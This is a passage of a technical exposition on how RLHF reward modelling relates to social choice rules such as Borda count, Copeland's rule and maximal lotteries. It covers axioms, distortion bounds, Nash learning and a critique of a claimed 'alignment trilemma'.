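Consider a single prompt under ideal conditions. Comparisons are unlimited, every response has its own freely adjustable reward, and both responses in each pair come independently from a distribution D. Let P(y≻z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, with 1/2 for a response paired with itself. Training minimises

L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y≻z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

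where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y≻z),

with both sums over z. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a random response from D. The left-hand side is a function of r(y) that is the same for every response and always increasing, because σ is increasing. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929.

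D plays the role that volume plays in Borda count over the occupancy polytope. Finding a winner no longer requires a hard search, because each response has its own score and a policy's expected reward is linear in the probabilities it assigns to responses.

In the earlier meeting-time example, 60 people rank three options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. If all three are equally common in the comparisons, the Borda scores are 0.57 for a, 0.63 for b and 0.30 for c, so b gets the highest reward. This result depends on D, because b scores higher than a only if c makes up more than a fifth of the compared responses.

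The final training step usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/λ).

Training thus multiplies a response's probability by a factor that increases with its Borda score, but a high-scoring response that was rare before training may stay rare. In the limit as λ goes to zero, the policy always gives the Borda winner.

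### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's answer. Every P(y≻z) then becomes 0 or 1, and the right-hand side of the equation becomes the share of responses that y beats in a majority vote. Ranking options by how many others they beat is Copeland's rule. (The best rewards may now be infinite, but a small penalty on large rewards keeps them finite.)

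In the meeting-time example, a beats both alternatives by 60 to 40, so it now gets the highest reward, although 40% of people rank it last. The winner has changed from b to a because of a step that developers regard as removing noise.

### Too few comparisons

One response's Borda score is easy to estimate because it is the mean of a yes-or-no variable. With 10,000 comparisons against random responses from D, the standard error is at most 0.005, however many responses the model could write. Estimating the scores of many responses at once is much harder. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the error from a finite sample for one prompt. When each person makes one comparison, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(μ√n), where n is the number of comparisons and μ is the probability of the rarest response. With 1,000 equally common responses, the bound becomes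 useful only after on the order of a million comparisons. For all the texts that a language model could write, the bound provides no guarantee. Developers therefore depend on the reward model to predict the rewards of responses that nobody compared.

The Borda result also requires the two responses in a pair to be independent. If some responses are mostly compared with strong responses and others with weak ones, the left-hand side of the equation is a different function for each response, and the rewards need not follow any common score. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes on pairs of language models and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

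### Clones in the comparison set

Language models tend to express the same answer in many different wordings, so each answer's share of D depends partly on chance in sampling. Suppose the compared responses are three wordings of a, two of b and one of c. Annotators are indifferent between wordings of the same answer, and none of them ranks c first. Option c then makes up a sixth of the set, and a has the highest reward. Adding a second wording of c raises its share to two sevenths and gives b the highest reward, even though no annotator's opinion has changed.

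Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. It represents each response as a point in space and weights it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. Several paraphrases of c divide one share between them, so adding another hardly changes the rewards, provided that people judge similar responses similarly.

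This remedy uses volumes again, but the operator can estimate them easily by drawing random points and counting how often each candidate is nearest. The result still depends on how the operator represents text as points and on the region of the space it includes.

### A reward model that penalises what everyone wants

A reward model that can score new responses can't give each one an independent reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest restricted case, which they call linear social choice. Each response has a list of known features, each annotator ranks responses by a weighted sum of them, and the reward must also be a weighted sum. They test two axioms:

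- Unanimity: if every annotator prefers y to z, then y gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some weighted sum agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards produce that ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model can violate both, as can minimising almost any other convex loss. This happens even when every annotator compares every pair.

In an example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), two annotators care only about helpfulness and a third cares only about harmlessness.

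| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | −15 | 0.85 |
| b | 1 | −4 | 0.43 |
| c′ | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.03 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two annotators rank the responses a, b, c′, c, and the third ranks them c′, c, b, a. The weighted sum that best fits their 18 comparisons is

−0.124 × helpfulness − 0.140 × harmlessness.

The learned reward function penalises both qualities, although every annotator wants one of them and nobody objects to the other. All three annotators prefer c′ to c, but c gets the higher reward. The second axiom fails too, because a reward function based on helpfulness alone would match the majority preference on every pair.

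This happens because 15 of the 18 comparisons involve a or b, and the annotators split two to one on each of those pairs. Fitting these pairs well requires a moderate reward gap for each, and with only two weights to adjust, the model comes close by making both negative. The other three comparisons all favour c′ over c, but the two responses have almost the same features, so ordering them correctly would take a large change in the weights and make the other gaps worse. This conflict would not arise if each response's reward could be set independently. The Borda score of c′ is well above that of c and equal to that of b.

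More flexible models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and that unanimity can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Their polynomial example needs k(k+1)+2 responses for degree k, so it takes more data as the model becomes more flexible, from four responses for a weighted sum (degree 1) to 112 for degree 10.

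These are worst cases, and developers often train the features along with the reward. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the axiom more relevant when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

### Repairing the axioms

Ge and colleagues show that majority labels restore majority consistency, but that every rule using only majority preferences can violate unanimity when rewards must be weighted sums. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some weighted sum can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The rule satisfies both majority consistency and unanimity, and requires solving on the order of m² linear programs for m responses.

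It assumes, however, that every annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops this assumption by adding a correction to each response's reward. A linear program finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. The corrections apply only to listed responses, so a second program also limits the errors of the weighted sum that will score new responses. On a dataset of real preferences about machine deliberation, this reduced violations by 16% compared with a linear Bradley-Terry model. Nasipuri and colleagues also note an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which can easily be corrected without changing the theorem.

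Better data can restore unanimity without a new rule. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for weighted sums, under suitable assumptions, when the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and are equally likely to point in any direction. For the Bradley-Terry model, a symmetry argument shows why. Let θ be the fitted weights, v_i the weights of annotator i, and u the difference in features between two responses. At the best fit, the average of σ(θ·u)u over all directions equals the average over annotators of the same expression with σ(θ·u) replaced by 1 if v_i·u is positive and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, the first average points along θ, and each annotator's contribution to the second points along v_i. The fitted weights therefore point in the direction of

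Σ v_i / |v_i|.

This amounts to adding the annotators' rewards after normalising them to equal variance. In the example, helpfulness would get twice the weight of harmlessness, so c′ would beat c. Majority consistency still fails because the third annotator still has some influence on pairs where the other two disagree with it.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A single list of rewards can't represent a cycle in majority preferences. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer a to b, 65% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. Any ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. A maximal lottery avoids this problem by selecting a response at random. On average, annotators prefer its response to one drawn from any other lottery at least half the time. In this example, the maximal lottery selects a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/6, and it ties exactly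 with each of the three responses.

Such a lottery always exists. In a game where two players each choose a response and score the share of annotators who prefer theirs, both players face the same rules. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each therefore has a strategy that scores at least half on average against anything the other does. This strategy is the lottery, and a linear program can find it when the list of responses is short.

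Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole policies. It looks for a policy π that maximises its lowest chance of winning, P(π≻π′), over all rival policies π′. Although nobody can list the responses, the developer can sample them, and Halpern and colleagues describe how a model can train by playing against its own earlier versions. A simple version of this self-play uses the update

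π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(η·P(y≻π_t)),

where η is a step size. P(y≻π_t) is the Borda score of y with the current policy in the role of D. The developer can estimate it by drawing a few responses from the current policy and asking annotators, or a model that predicts their choices, whether y is better.

This update is the multiplicative-weights method from game theory. With a suitable η, the average of the first T policies loses to a rival π′ with probability at most

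1/2 + √(KL/(2T)),

where KL is the divergence of π′ from the starting policy. The number of possible responses doesn't appear. Take a rival that always gives a response which the starting policy writes once in 22,000 attempts. Its divergence is 10, so 500 rounds are enough to limit its chance of winning to 60%. The guarantee assumes exact updates, which a neural network can only approximate.

Unlike α-approval, this search involves no yes-or-no choices, because the chance of winning is linear in each player's policy.

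Exact clones don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-clones can, however close the resemblance. Maximal lotteries also don't protect minorities. In the meeting-time example, the maximal lottery always picks option a, which the veto core excludes.

### How much welfare each method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the average benefit to users. They assume that each person's utility u for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that the person prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). Choices become less random as β increases. At β = 4.6, someone choosing between a response with utility 1 and a response with utility 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

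Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose a small minority has utility 1 for response a and 0 for everything else, while the majority has a small positive utility for everything except a. The groups can have sizes at which every pair of responses splits annotators evenly. Comparisons then contain no information about which response is a, although its average utility is higher by a factor of up to

K = (β/2)·(1+e^(−β))/(1−e^(−β)).

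If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below K when there are many responses, even with unlimited data. The comparisons lack the necessary information, so more computing time would not help.

Nash learning achieves exactly K. The proof starts from the fact that its policy π wins at least half the time against the policy π* with the highest average utility. Since the curve σ lies between suitable straight lines, the chance that y beats z is at most

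1/2 + β(u(y)/4 − ℓ·u(z)), with ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

Averaging over people and responses shows that a quarter of π's average utility is at least ℓ times π*'s average utility. The ratio of π*'s average utility to π's is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals K.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, improved the bound for Borda count from K² to 2K. They assume that people submit complete rankings with random errors of the same kind and that every opponent counts equally.

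| Method | Distortion | At β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least K | 2.3 |
| Nash learning | K | 2.3 |
| Borda count, pairs drawn independently from any D | At most K² | 5.5 |
| Borda count, all opponents weighted equally | At most 2K | 4.7 |
| Copeland's rule | At most 2K | 4.7 |
| Random dictatorship | Grows with the number of responses | No fixed limit |
| RLHF with a limit on KL divergence | Grows at least exponentially in β | No general upper bound known |

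Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the Borda winner, so the Borda bounds apply to it. For large β, Borda count and Copeland's rule can both have a distortion close to β, about twice that of Nash learning. Random dictatorship is strategyproof but does badly because it uses only first choices.

A KL limit makes RLHF much less reliable. In an example based on the proof by Gölz and colleagues, β is 10, and nearly everyone has utility 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b. The other 18 people in 100,000 have utility 1 for b and 0 for a and c. If c is 50,000 times as common in the comparisons as a or b, the rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Both nearly always lose, but b wins slightly more often because of its few supporters, so it gets the higher reward. If the original policy almost never writes c and the KL limit prevents training from changing that, RLHF chooses b, although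 a has about 550 times the average utility.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the distribution of compared responses and the distribution of responses the model writes. It is an open question how high RLHF's distortion can be when the two distributions match. If the two responses in a pair aren't independent, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both cases, relative to the best policy within the same KL limit.

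These bounds concern averages, so a method with low distortion can still serve a minority badly. They also depend on comparing utilities between people, which rules based on quantiles avoid.

### A claimed impossibility for large populations

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no form of RLHF can be representative, robust and computationally tractable at the same time for a large and diverse population. They call this the alignment trilemma and define its three parts as follows:

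- A policy is ε-representative if the estimate of its average value to the population is within ε of the truth.
- A procedure is tractable if its running time is polynomial in the amount of data and the problem's dimension, and the data it needs is polynomial in the dimension, 1/ε and log(1/δ).
- A policy is δ-robust if, with probability at least 1−δ over a random disturbance, its average value stays above a minimum V_min. Disturbances include unusual inputs, corrupted data and changes over time.

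They state that achieving both representativeness and robustness takes at least on the order of

κ·2ᵈ/(ε²nδ)

operations, where d is the number of dimensions of the context and n is the size of the population. This is more than polynomial if d grows faster than log n. But they don't define κ or prove the bound, and they describe their arguments as "complexity sketches". Since n is in the denominator, the stated cost falls as the population grows, which contradicts the claim that large populations cause the difficulty.

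The amount of computation becomes exponential when Sahoo and colleagues replace a random disturbance with the worst one. Their ideal policy maximises its average value under the most damaging disturbance possible. With d yes-or-no features there are 2ᵈ contexts, and if these have nothing in common, finding the one where a policy fails can require checking them all. For d = 50, that is about 10¹⁵ checks. The search would be just as hard with a single user, so disagreement between users doesn't cause the difficulty.

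Sahoo and colleagues' formal definitions are much easier to satisfy than their figure of 10 to 100 million samples for global representation suggests. If values lie between 0 and 1, asking 38,000 randomly chosen people gives a policy's average value to within 0.01 with probability 99.9%. This number doesn't depend on the population's size, and neither does the number of samples needed to find a statement in the ε-veto core.

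Sampling also works for robustness as they define it. If a policy passes under 3,000 random disturbances, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whether there are 50 context features or 5,000. Estimating the average value to within 0.01 under every one of these disturbances would take about 230 million judgements, which is a large number but not exponential in d. However, the number of disturbances grows in proportion to 1/δ, which is faster than the log(1/δ) allowed by their definition of tractability. In that definition, δ is the chance that the procedure fails, but elsewhere they use it for the share of disturbances under which the policy fails.

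The trilemma as stated is false unless V_min is high. Suppose refusing every request has the same value under all disturbances, and that value is above V_min. Then always refusing is perfectly robust, and a survey can estimate its average value.

Representativeness in this sense also does little to protect minorities. A policy that pleases 90% of people and harms the rest is perfectly representative if the estimate of its average value is correct. Protecting groups requires a different condition, such as the policy's membership in the veto core.

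Sahoo and colleagues' criticism of how developers recruit annotators is better supported. They report that typical projects collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, mostly from people in Western, educated and rich societies. The sampling bounds assume that everyone in the population is equally likely to take part. If a developer recruits in only one country, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of that country's average but doesn't reduce the error for the rest of the world.
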